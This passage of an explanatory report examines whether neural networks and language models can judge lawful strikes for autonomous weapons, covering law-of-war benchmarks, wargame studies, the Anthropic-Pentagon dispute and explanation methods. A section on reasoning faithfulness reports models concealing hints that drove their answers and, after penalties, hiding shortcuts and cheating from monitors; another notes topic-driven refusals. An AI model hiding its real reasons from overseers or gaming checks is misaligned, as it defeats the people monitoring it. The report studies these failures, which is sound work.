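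Suppose that engineers overcame all this and the module matched military lawyers on 93 per cent of 1,000 test strikes. If 900 of these were easy, it could have matched them on every easy one and only 30 of the 100 hard ones. Even a much better score would leave out the legal reasons for each verdict, which the law requires the people who use the weapon to have. A legal reason connects a rule to the facts of a particular attack, for example that the vehicle was carrying ammunition to the front and that the attacker expected no civilians within range of the blast. Because a training label records only the verdict, two lawyers can approve the same strike for different reasons, one of them mistaken, and the network receives the same "permitted" from both.

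When lawyers argue from earlier cases, they say which similarities matter, and an opponent can reply that a difference matters more. A learned verdict of "permitted, 0.93" gives no reason that anyone could dispute. Engineers could add a component that states a reason, as language models that write out their reasoning appear to do, but they would have to show that the stated reason had produced the verdict. Without such a reason, a commander who wants to rely on the module has to find the rule and the facts that would justify the strike herself. If she cannot, the module's record of agreeing with lawyers on other strikes does not make this one lawful.

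## Language models as ethical and legal reasoners

Language models are neural networks trained to continue text, and the best-known are those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can write out reasons for a verdict, whereas a moral classifier usually returns only a label.

To use a language model as an ethical module, engineers would first need a program that describes the scene in words, using the classifier's labels, the map and the robot's other data. The model would receive this description along with the rules of engagement and the relevant articles of IHL. Engineers would instruct it to end its reasoning with "permit" or "refuse", and the robot's software would act on that word.

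For the personnel carrier parked 80 metres from a shrine, the model might write that the carrier is a military objective, that the rules of engagement forbid attacks within 200 metres of a place of worship, and that the robot must therefore hold fire.

### How the model arrives at a verdict

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, picks one token and adds it to the text. Then it repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer of n tokens is

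P(w₁ … wₙ | input) = Πₜ P(wₜ | input, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Each token can depend on all the tokens before it, so the model's written reasons can influence its verdict only if it writes them first.

Software often picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If "refuse" has a probability of 0.8 after a set of reasons and "permit" has 0.2, one run in five will permit the strike on the same facts. Engineers can remove most of this variation by always taking the most probable token. Even then, the 0.8 measures how likely the model is to write "refuse", which is different from the probability that refusing is legally correct.

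The main attraction of these models is their breadth. Guarini's small network and Arkin's governor would both fail to account for a dam above a village unless someone had provided for it in advance. A language model has been trained on enormous amounts of text, including treaties and legal commentary, and its output may well mention that the dam has special protection. It can also answer without first being trained on thousands of labelled strikes, although engineers would still need labelled strikes to measure how often it is right.

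### Justifying a verdict and explaining it

Arkin objected that neural networks give people no explanation after a decision. A language model seems to meet this objection, because its output can include a rule and the facts that make it apply. An operator can then check whether the shrine is there and whether the distance in the rules is 200 metres, much as they can with the governor's log.

The governor reports the constraint that blocked the shot, whereas a language model's reasons are further output from the same network that produced the verdict. Those reasons may justify the verdict on the facts and the law without accurately explaining how the model reached it.

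If a military lawyer reads the module's reasons before every strike, a good justification may be enough, because she can test the argument without knowing what happened inside the network. In an autonomous weapon, nobody reads the reasons before the shot. Their main use would be to help testers predict what the module will do in other cases and to help investigators find out what went wrong. Both groups need an explanation that gives the actual reason for the decision. Suppose the module approved a strike because the report mentioned a town that often appears in news about insurgents, but its stated reason was that the vehicle was carrying ammunition. Engineers who tightened the rule on ammunition would not fix the fault.

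As with the governor, even a true explanation may rest on a wrong label from the classifier.

### Tests on the law of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The models had to recommend a course of action in situations involving, for example, human shields, cultural sites or military targets next to hospitals. Three experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists. Three language models then used the checklists to grade the answers and settled legal questions by majority vote.

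The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendations met. The last three models in the table are small enough to run on a laptop, and so perhaps on a robot.

| Model | Compliance score (%) | Scenarios refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0 | 2.9 |
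| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0 | 1.5 |

A model that scores 92 per cent may still violate the law in many strikes, because a strike can involve several legal constraints. If there are three and the model respects each with a probability of 0.92, independently of the others, it will respect all three only about 78 per cent of the time. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27 per cent. The large commercial models mostly made subtle errors, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several objectives. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

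The three graders, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the four highest scorers, so each helped to grade its own answers. The checklists limit favouritism, which could hardly explain the gap between 92 and 31 per cent, but a difference of a few points between two large models may mean little. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

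Models that identified more of the applicable constraints also complied with more of them. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happen because a model fails to notice a constraint, not because it knowingly breaks one. That is plausible, but a more capable model would probably do better on both measures anyway. A stronger test would count violations only where the model had identified the constraint.

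A model's refusals are a poor guide to its legal judgement. The commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused any set in the former Soviet Union, which Li and colleagues considered just as violent. The researchers had removed the place names, so the models must have responded to other clues. A weapon that refused in this way would hold fire because of the topic, regardless of whether the law allowed it to fire.

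### What fits on a robot

The best-scoring models run in data centres, which a robot can reach only while its radio link works. Engineers often use quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, to fit a model into a small computer. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights reduces the number of values each weight can take from 65,536 to 16, and cuts the memory for three billion weights from about 6 gigabytes to 1.5.

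When Li and colleagues reduced the small models from 16 bits to 4, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance score fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, and the other two models' scores fell to 12.0 and 14.5 per cent. The 16-bit versions took 27 to 31 seconds to reach a decision on a gaming laptop. A carrier moving at 30 kilometres an hour would travel about 220 to 260 metres in that time, enough to reach the shrine from well outside the forbidden distance. Even the 4-bit versions met a five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios.

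Better chips or models trained for the task may fix much of this. For now, though, a large model's compliance score is no evidence about a smaller version that an army could install in a drone.

### Wargames and the effect of a place name

Researchers have also used language models as players in simulated conflicts. In an influential 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had models play rival nations and scored how far each crisis escalated. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts this method to measure which targets models choose.

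Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three language models. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed nations for 14 turns. Every turn, the model wrote out each nation's reasoning and chose up to three actions for it from a list of 30. The list included talks, as well as strikes on military targets, dual-use targets such as power stations and railway stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

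LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The six nations could together take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1's average was about 1.4 per cent of the maximum. All three models are now old, and real commanders do not choose targets from a list with entries such as "Civilian Hospital". But the list stated what each of these targets was, so the models did not mistake them for something else.

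The simulations also became more harmful as they went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an estimated number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Testing a model on one strike at a time would miss such a drift, but a robot on a six-hour patrol might make a series of decisions with access to a record of the earlier ones.

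Drinkall also tested sensitivity to wording by changing only the region where the crisis took place. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many strikes on dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. The region had no clear effect on strikes against purely civilian targets. A place name could sometimes be legally relevant if it indicated who lives near a target, but the scenarios were otherwise identical, so a difference of 82 per cent is hard to justify.

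An earlier approach, which Drinkall attributes to Mavi and colleagues (2025), measures how often models refuse openly unlawful orders. This is a useful minimum test, but few real orders are openly unlawful, and a model that refuses to bomb a hospital may still misjudge an order to bomb a railway station used by both troops and commuters.

Models have done worse on a test of reasoning about human rights law, a field related to but separate from IHL, than on WARBENCH. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a pilot set of scenarios annotated by human rights lawyers and other professionals. Models' overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577 out of 1, and their scores on individual tasks from 0.025 to 0.774. One possible reason for the gap is that WARBENCH mainly scores whether a plan is lawful, and a cautious model can produce a lawful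 plan despite weak legal reasoning. The human rights benchmark scores models on stages of the reasoning, such as identifying the issue and the rule.

### DARPA's search for a measure

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which is meant to produce tests rather than an ethical module. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme is meant to measure both how ethically difficult a proposed use of autonomy is and how ready a particular system is for it. Measuring both seems sensible, since a score of 95 per cent on attacks against isolated tanks is less impressive than the same score in a crowded town.

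DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values into parts, find ways to quantify them and build a prototype evaluation system. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*, the programme also plans an "ethical autonomy language" that testers could use to describe how difficult a scenario is. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the intended framework with technology readiness levels, a widely used scale for how close an invention is to practical use.

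DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach, in a programme planned to last 24 months. COVAR received $8 million for one of them, and ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) describes another award, to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales. The programme's public descriptions list aims and contracts but no scores for any weapon or model, so readers can't yet tell from them whether the seven approaches would agree about the same robot.

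DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, concerns difficult decisions on which experts disagree. Its main test case is medical triage, or deciding which casualty to treat first. Researchers try to match an algorithm to the values of a chosen decision-maker rather than look for one correct answer, and they study whether people would then trust the algorithm with the decision.

The DARPA-funded paper *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes of decision-makers, such as fairness and a belief that some patients deserve treatment more than others. The researchers described an attribute in the model's instructions and measured how well the model's choices matched that attribute. They found that instructions could move models towards an attribute without further training. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment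 in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) compared language models with older methods, such as reasoning from similar past cases, at matching people with different attitudes to risk. The two approaches did about equally well, which suggests that a large neural network may not be necessary when the choice is simple enough to describe with a few attributes.

Setting the module to match a particular officer suits decisions that the law leaves open. Two commanders may reasonably differ over how long to wait for a better view of a target, and an army could specify which one the module should follow. The method suits prohibitions badly, since no commander's personal values can make an attack on civilians lawful. Proportionality judgements fall in between. The method would at least show whose judgement the module was copying, but an army that wanted more strikes approved could choose a more permissive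 officer.

### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove the answer

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by changing something in the input and observing the effect on both the answer and the stated reasons. Asking the model whether its reasoning is faithful is not enough, because its reply might be unfaithful too.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which models received worked examples whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their written explanations gave reasons for A based on the question's content and almost never mentioned the pattern.

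Developers train newer models to write much longer reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether the reasoning of two such models mentioned what had influenced their answers. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If a model changed its answer to C when given the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

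A military module would receive many such hints. A report might note that an intelligence officer "believes the house is hostile", and the module might approve a strike largely because of that remark but give the vehicles parked outside as its reason. A reviewer who read only the stated reasons would think the vehicles had been enough evidence for the module to approve the strike.

In another test, reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably had not relied on the written reasoning. The results varied widely between tasks, which suggests that written reasons may be least informative in easy cases. A model could work out that 80 metres is less than 200 without using its written steps. It may need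 those steps for a harder calculation, and they are then more likely to show how it reached its verdict.

Li and colleagues report that explicit reasoning greatly reduced unintentional violations of IHL in WARBENCH. That is a good argument for having a model reason before it answers, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict. Writing out its reasoning may help a model notice a hospital, even if the text leaves out some of the other things that influenced the verdict.

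The prompt can make the problem worse. *DecisionFlow* (2025) includes a sample prompt for military medical triage that describes an ethical stance and requires a detailed explanation adhering to it, followed by the number of the chosen answer. A model that follows this prompt will use the language of the stance whether or not the stance determined its choice. Likewise, a model instructed to justify each strike under the principle of proportionality will reliably write about proportionality, even if the principle had no effect on its decision.

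Training can also make reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The first figure alone could easily have been mistaken for better behaviour. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model that they penalised heavily for reasoning openly about cheating on coding tasks learned to hide the intention and still cheated often.

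An army could easily make the mistake of deliberately grading a module's reasoning during training. If military lawyers mark the reasoning down whenever it mentions a person's ethnicity, the module may stop using ethnicity, or it may only stop mentioning it, and the lawyers would see the same improvement either way. They would do better to leave the reasoning ungraded and test the verdicts, for example by changing the ethnicity in otherwise identical reports.

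The same kind of test could check any reason in a module's output. If the stated reason for refusing a strike is a shrine, testers can remove the shrine and see whether the verdict changes. They can also change details that do not appear in the stated reasons. Drinkall did this by comparing regions for strikes on dual-use targets, but left the analysis of the models' written reasoning to later research, so the comparison does not show whether the region ever appeared among Gemini-2.5's stated reasons. Such tests reveal what affects the verdict only in the cases that people think to try. Inspecting the network's internals might reveal influences that nobody had suspected.

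### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of whether language models are reliable enough to control weapons led to a legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

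In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave reliability as the main reason for the company's refusal on autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons may one day prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic, who added that AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, which could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation.

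The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that access for all lawful purposes would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over the military's operational decisions. The Pentagon's demand for this access was part of a wider policy. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, explains that a January 2026 Pentagon strategy called for an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts and stated that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

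Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly answering different questions. A model may be unable to perform a lawful task reliably, so a promise to obey the law doesn't fully answer Anthropic's concern. But the Pentagon can reasonably say that an army should judge the reliability of its own weapons. Rosen argues that company contracts are no substitute for proper rules on military AI. This seems right whichever side one favours, because a restriction in one supplier's contract no longer applies when the army changes supplier.

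On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI the same day. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that OpenAI's head of national security defended the deal because it limits the models to the cloud, which she said would keep them from being integrated directly into weapons. This limit is a technical barrier for a robot that has to work without a radio link, but a weaker one for a connected weapon, which could in principle receive its choice of target from a model in a distant data centre.

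Opacity was also part of the Pentagon's case. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memorandum that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for this. Anthropic cannot change a model, shut it down or read the military's prompts after delivery, and the restrictions on use exist only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If opacity is a reason for caution, it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

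Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The courts reached opposite results, but neither had to decide whether Claude could reliably choose targets. On 27 August the court in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

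On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it. The same day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said this was because Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development,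 a broader description than the two restrictions in the court record.

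## What explanation methods reveal about a network's decision

A network that recognises vehicles returns only a class and a score. It can't write out reasons for its decision, as a language model can, so engineers who want to know why it chose a label need separate techniques, called explanation methods.

Suppose the robot on the valley road photographs a canvas-covered truck parked in front of a row of tents. Its classifier returns "military truck, 0.91". The raw scores before softmax are 3.1 for a military truck, 0.5 for a civilian truck and −0.6 for a tractor. The truck belongs to a relief organisation and the tents shelter refugees, but the robot's software has no record of either fact. The methods below all start from this photograph. The numbers are invented.

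### Heat maps

A heat map colours an image according to how strongly each pixel influences a score. The simplest kind calculates ∂S/∂x for every pixel x, where S is the raw score for "military truck". This derivative is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Another common method, Grad-CAM, uses the last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of coarse grids that respond to different patterns. It weights each grid by its average effect on the score and adds them together, which gives a smoother but blurrier map.

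For the truck, the map might be bright over the canvas and the tents. An operator who saw it could reasonably become suspicious, because tents are not part of a vehicle. But the map shows only locations, so a bright patch on the canvas could reflect its ribbed shape, its temperature or its contrast with the ground. The simple version can also miss an important pixel if the score has levelled off and no longer changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. Producing a heat map takes only a few times as long as the classification, so a robot could do it during an engagement.

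Heat maps can look convincing even when they reflect very little of what a network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published what they called sanity checks, in which they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change drastically. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, a popular method at the time, still produced much the same picture of the object. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without classifying anything.

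A map that passes this check depends on the weights, but the pixels it highlights may not matter to the decision. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues erased the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network on the damaged images and measured how far its accuracy fell. Several standard methods did no better than picking pixels at random. Erasing 90 per cent of the pixels at random reduced accuracy only from about 77 to 64 per cent, which shows that photographs contain a lot of redundant information.

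In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied a problem closer to the one a weapon tester faces. They trained networks to rely on false clues, then examined whether explanation methods would expose a clue to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for clues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps sometimes also highlighted a false clue that the network was not using. A tester might notice that a classifier was relying on tents but never notice that it was relying on the slight blur of one particular camera.

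Heat maps can be more useful when people already suspect that a network relies on a particular clue. Shaya cites a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network that was 97.6 per cent accurate on the MSTAR radar benchmark. For six of the ten vehicle types, the network relied on the ground around the vehicle.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an image, the players are parts of the picture and the winnings are the class score. To calculate a part's value, a program starts with every part missing, restores the parts one at a time and records how much the score rises when that part returns. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average:

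φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, S is any group of parts that does not include part i, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

Two parts, the truck and its surroundings, have only two possible orders. Suppose the raw score for "military truck" is 0 with both parts missing, 1.5 with only the truck, 0.6 with only the surroundings and 3.1 with both.

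| Order | Truck adds | Surroundings add |
|---|---|---|
| Truck first | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Surroundings first | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The two values add up to 3.1, so the method accounts for the whole score and attributes about 35 per cent of it to the surroundings. Erasing the surroundings from the complete photograph would reduce the score by more than half, from 3.1 to 1.5. The drop is larger than 35 per cent because the truck and the tents together add 1.0 more than they do separately, and the method splits that extra amount equally between them.

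The result also depends on what replaces a missing part, called the baseline, so a Shapley value means little unless the tester also reports the baseline. If the baseline is a black rectangle, for example, the network may respond to the rectangle itself. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which introduces a method that explains images in terms of geometric shapes, compares several baselines by measuring how quickly the network's score recovers as the most important parts return. The method scored 0.875 with mid-grey and 0.882 with the image's average colour, but only 0.786 with black, mainly because black areas made satellite images look too unlike the training data.

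Exact Shapley values take a long time to calculate when an image is divided into many parts. Two parts require four runs of the network, but 20 require more than a million, which would take nearly six hours at 20 milliseconds each. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a random sample of the combinations of parts. A robot could calculate the separate contributions of a vehicle and its surroundings during an engagement, but a finer analysis would usually have to wait until afterwards.

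### How much of a radar classification comes from the ground

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values to measure how much networks rely on the ground around the vehicles in MSTAR. It divides each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, known as clutter, and calculates how much each region contributes to the score for the correct class. Clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent across eight networks, four of which are shown in the table.

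| Network | Clutter (%) | Vehicle (%) | Shadow (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27 | 53 | 20 | 97.2 |
| A-ConvNet | 36 | 45 | 20 | 95.7 |
| ResNet50 | 38 | 36 | 26 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 50 | 27 | 23 | 98.2 |

ConvNeXtTiny, the most accurate of the eight networks, also relied most on the ground. In A-ConvNet, the vehicle had a negative value for the four vehicle types that stood out least from their surroundings, meaning its presence lowered the score for the right answer.

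Li and colleagues also tested where this reliance on clutter came from. In the original images, the contrast in brightness between vehicle and ground differed by vehicle type. When they randomised that contrast, clutter contributed less. Larger networks still relied on it, apparently by using the ground's texture, which the change had left intact.

The percentages for the same network can differ between studies. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) gives clutter a share of 55.71 per cent in a network called MVGGNet, whereas Li and colleagues gave it 34 per cent. The 2023 paper used different test conditions and only two regions, the vehicle and the clutter, and it describes the Shapley value as a rough estimate.

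Shaya's experiments with erased vehicles measured the background clue more directly. On MSTAR, a network identified 73.3 per cent of the vehicles from only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On the newer ATRNet-STAR, it identified 63.3 per cent from the background alone when the training and test images came from the same scenes, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. The position of the erased square explained little of this, since a network given only that position scored 5.2 per cent. A network that other researchers had pretrained on radar images scored even higher without the vehicle, at 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR.

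These experiments show that the background contains a clue, but a network trained on complete images might still ignore it, since the vehicle alone was enough for 98.5 per cent accuracy on MSTAR. Altering the images given to a trained network provides stronger evidence of whether it uses the background. Shaya reports that Belloni and colleagues reduced a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent by erasing the ground, and to 27 per cent by erasing the vehicle. Part of each drop may have occurred because the network had never been given images with large areas missing.

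Shaya recommends publishing background-only and vehicle-only accuracy beside every main score. This takes two extra training runs per test, which an army could reasonably require of a supplier.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. If testers digitally remove the tents, the truck's raw score falls to 1.5. If the other raw scores stay the same, the confidence falls from 0.91 to 0.67, and a robot with a threshold of 0.90 would hold fire. To change the label to "civilian truck", the testers might also have to replace the canvas with a white metal body.

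A counterfactual is often more useful to an investigator than a coloured patch, because it connects a feature to what the robot would have done. But several counterfactuals can be true at once. Removing the canvas might also have brought the confidence below 0.90, so calling the tents *the* reason for the label would be misleading. The smallest change that alters the label may not help, because it could be a scattering of faint specks like those in an adversarial example. Testers can insist on realistic changes, but then they choose which features to examine and may leave out the one that mattered.

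A robot could blank out the surroundings and run its classifier again in a fraction of a second. Editing an image realistically takes longer, particularly a radar image. Removing a truck's cover changes how the whole vehicle reflects the signal, so testers would need a physical simulation or new measurements.

### Concept tests

Concept tests begin with an idea that people already have, such as "tents". In a well-known version that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, engineers collect pictures with tents and random pictures without them. They record the network's internal values at one layer for every picture and find the direction, d, that best separates the two groups. For each photograph of a military truck, they then calculate

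(∂S/∂h) · d

where h is the list of internal values. If the result is positive, a small shift in the direction of "tents" would raise the military-truck score. If it is positive for 85 of 100 photographs, the concept's score is 0.85. Engineers repeat the test with meaningless concepts made from random pictures, since a high score can arise by chance.

A linear probe is a simpler tool that only finds a direction in a model's internal values that represents a concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a researcher who averages these values over many contexts involving cats to find a "cat" direction. If a probe detects tents, the internal values contain information about tents, but the model's label may not depend on that information.

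Concept tests can reveal a network's general tendencies, such as associating tents with armies, but they do not establish that such a tendency decided the label for this particular truck. If most of the tents in the chosen pictures stand on sand, the direction may represent sand instead of tents. Engineers do most of the work before a mission, and calculating one result for a new photograph is quick. The main weakness is that engineers can test only the concepts they think of.

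### Neurons and internal features

Researchers can look for unsuspected clues by examining individual neurons inside the network, each of which is a single output within a layer. They collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly and work out what those images have in common. Then they change the neuron's value or switch it off to measure its effect.

In a simplified case, only two neurons contribute to the truck's raw score. One responds to ribbed canvas and adds 1.5, while the other responds to tents near a vehicle and adds 1.6. This breakdown is exact at the last layer. A real network may have hundreds of contributing neurons. Someone would also have to trace the tent neuron's inputs back through the earlier layers to find out why it was active.

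OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* gives an example with ordinary photographs, in which a map of a network's internal features suggested that the network used noodles to distinguish woks from frying pans. Researchers confirmed that noodles affected the label by adding them to the corner of a picture, which fooled the network 45 per cent of the time.

For years, many researchers considered individual neurons poor units for explaining a network. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reports that DeepMind deleted neurons that clearly responded to one class and found little effect on performance. Anthropic (2023) pointed to a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate such mixtures into cleaner features. By 2025, according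 to Astral Codex Ten, these features had also proved disappointing. Different teams obtained different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to almost any awe-inspiring text.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape. He also reports that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without a larger network or different training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90 per cent of these have one main function. About 7 per cent have two related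 functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In 2023 his team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two percentages are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL. That is still a large improvement, though some of it may come from a looser definition of one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

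In a more detailed study in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in another language model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations at each step in the part of the model they studied increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The team accepts that some neurons do mix unrelated meanings.

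In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons contribute to its output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron made the same contribution in two seemingly unrelated contexts, pushing the model towards the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of what activated this neuron did not mention "John", so an investigator who read only that description would have missed what the neuron did.

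Even if each part of a network is readable, there may be too many parts for anyone to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000, although the largest used a smaller share of its neurons. Explaining one narrow behaviour may take far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar test.

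### How far this applies to military perception

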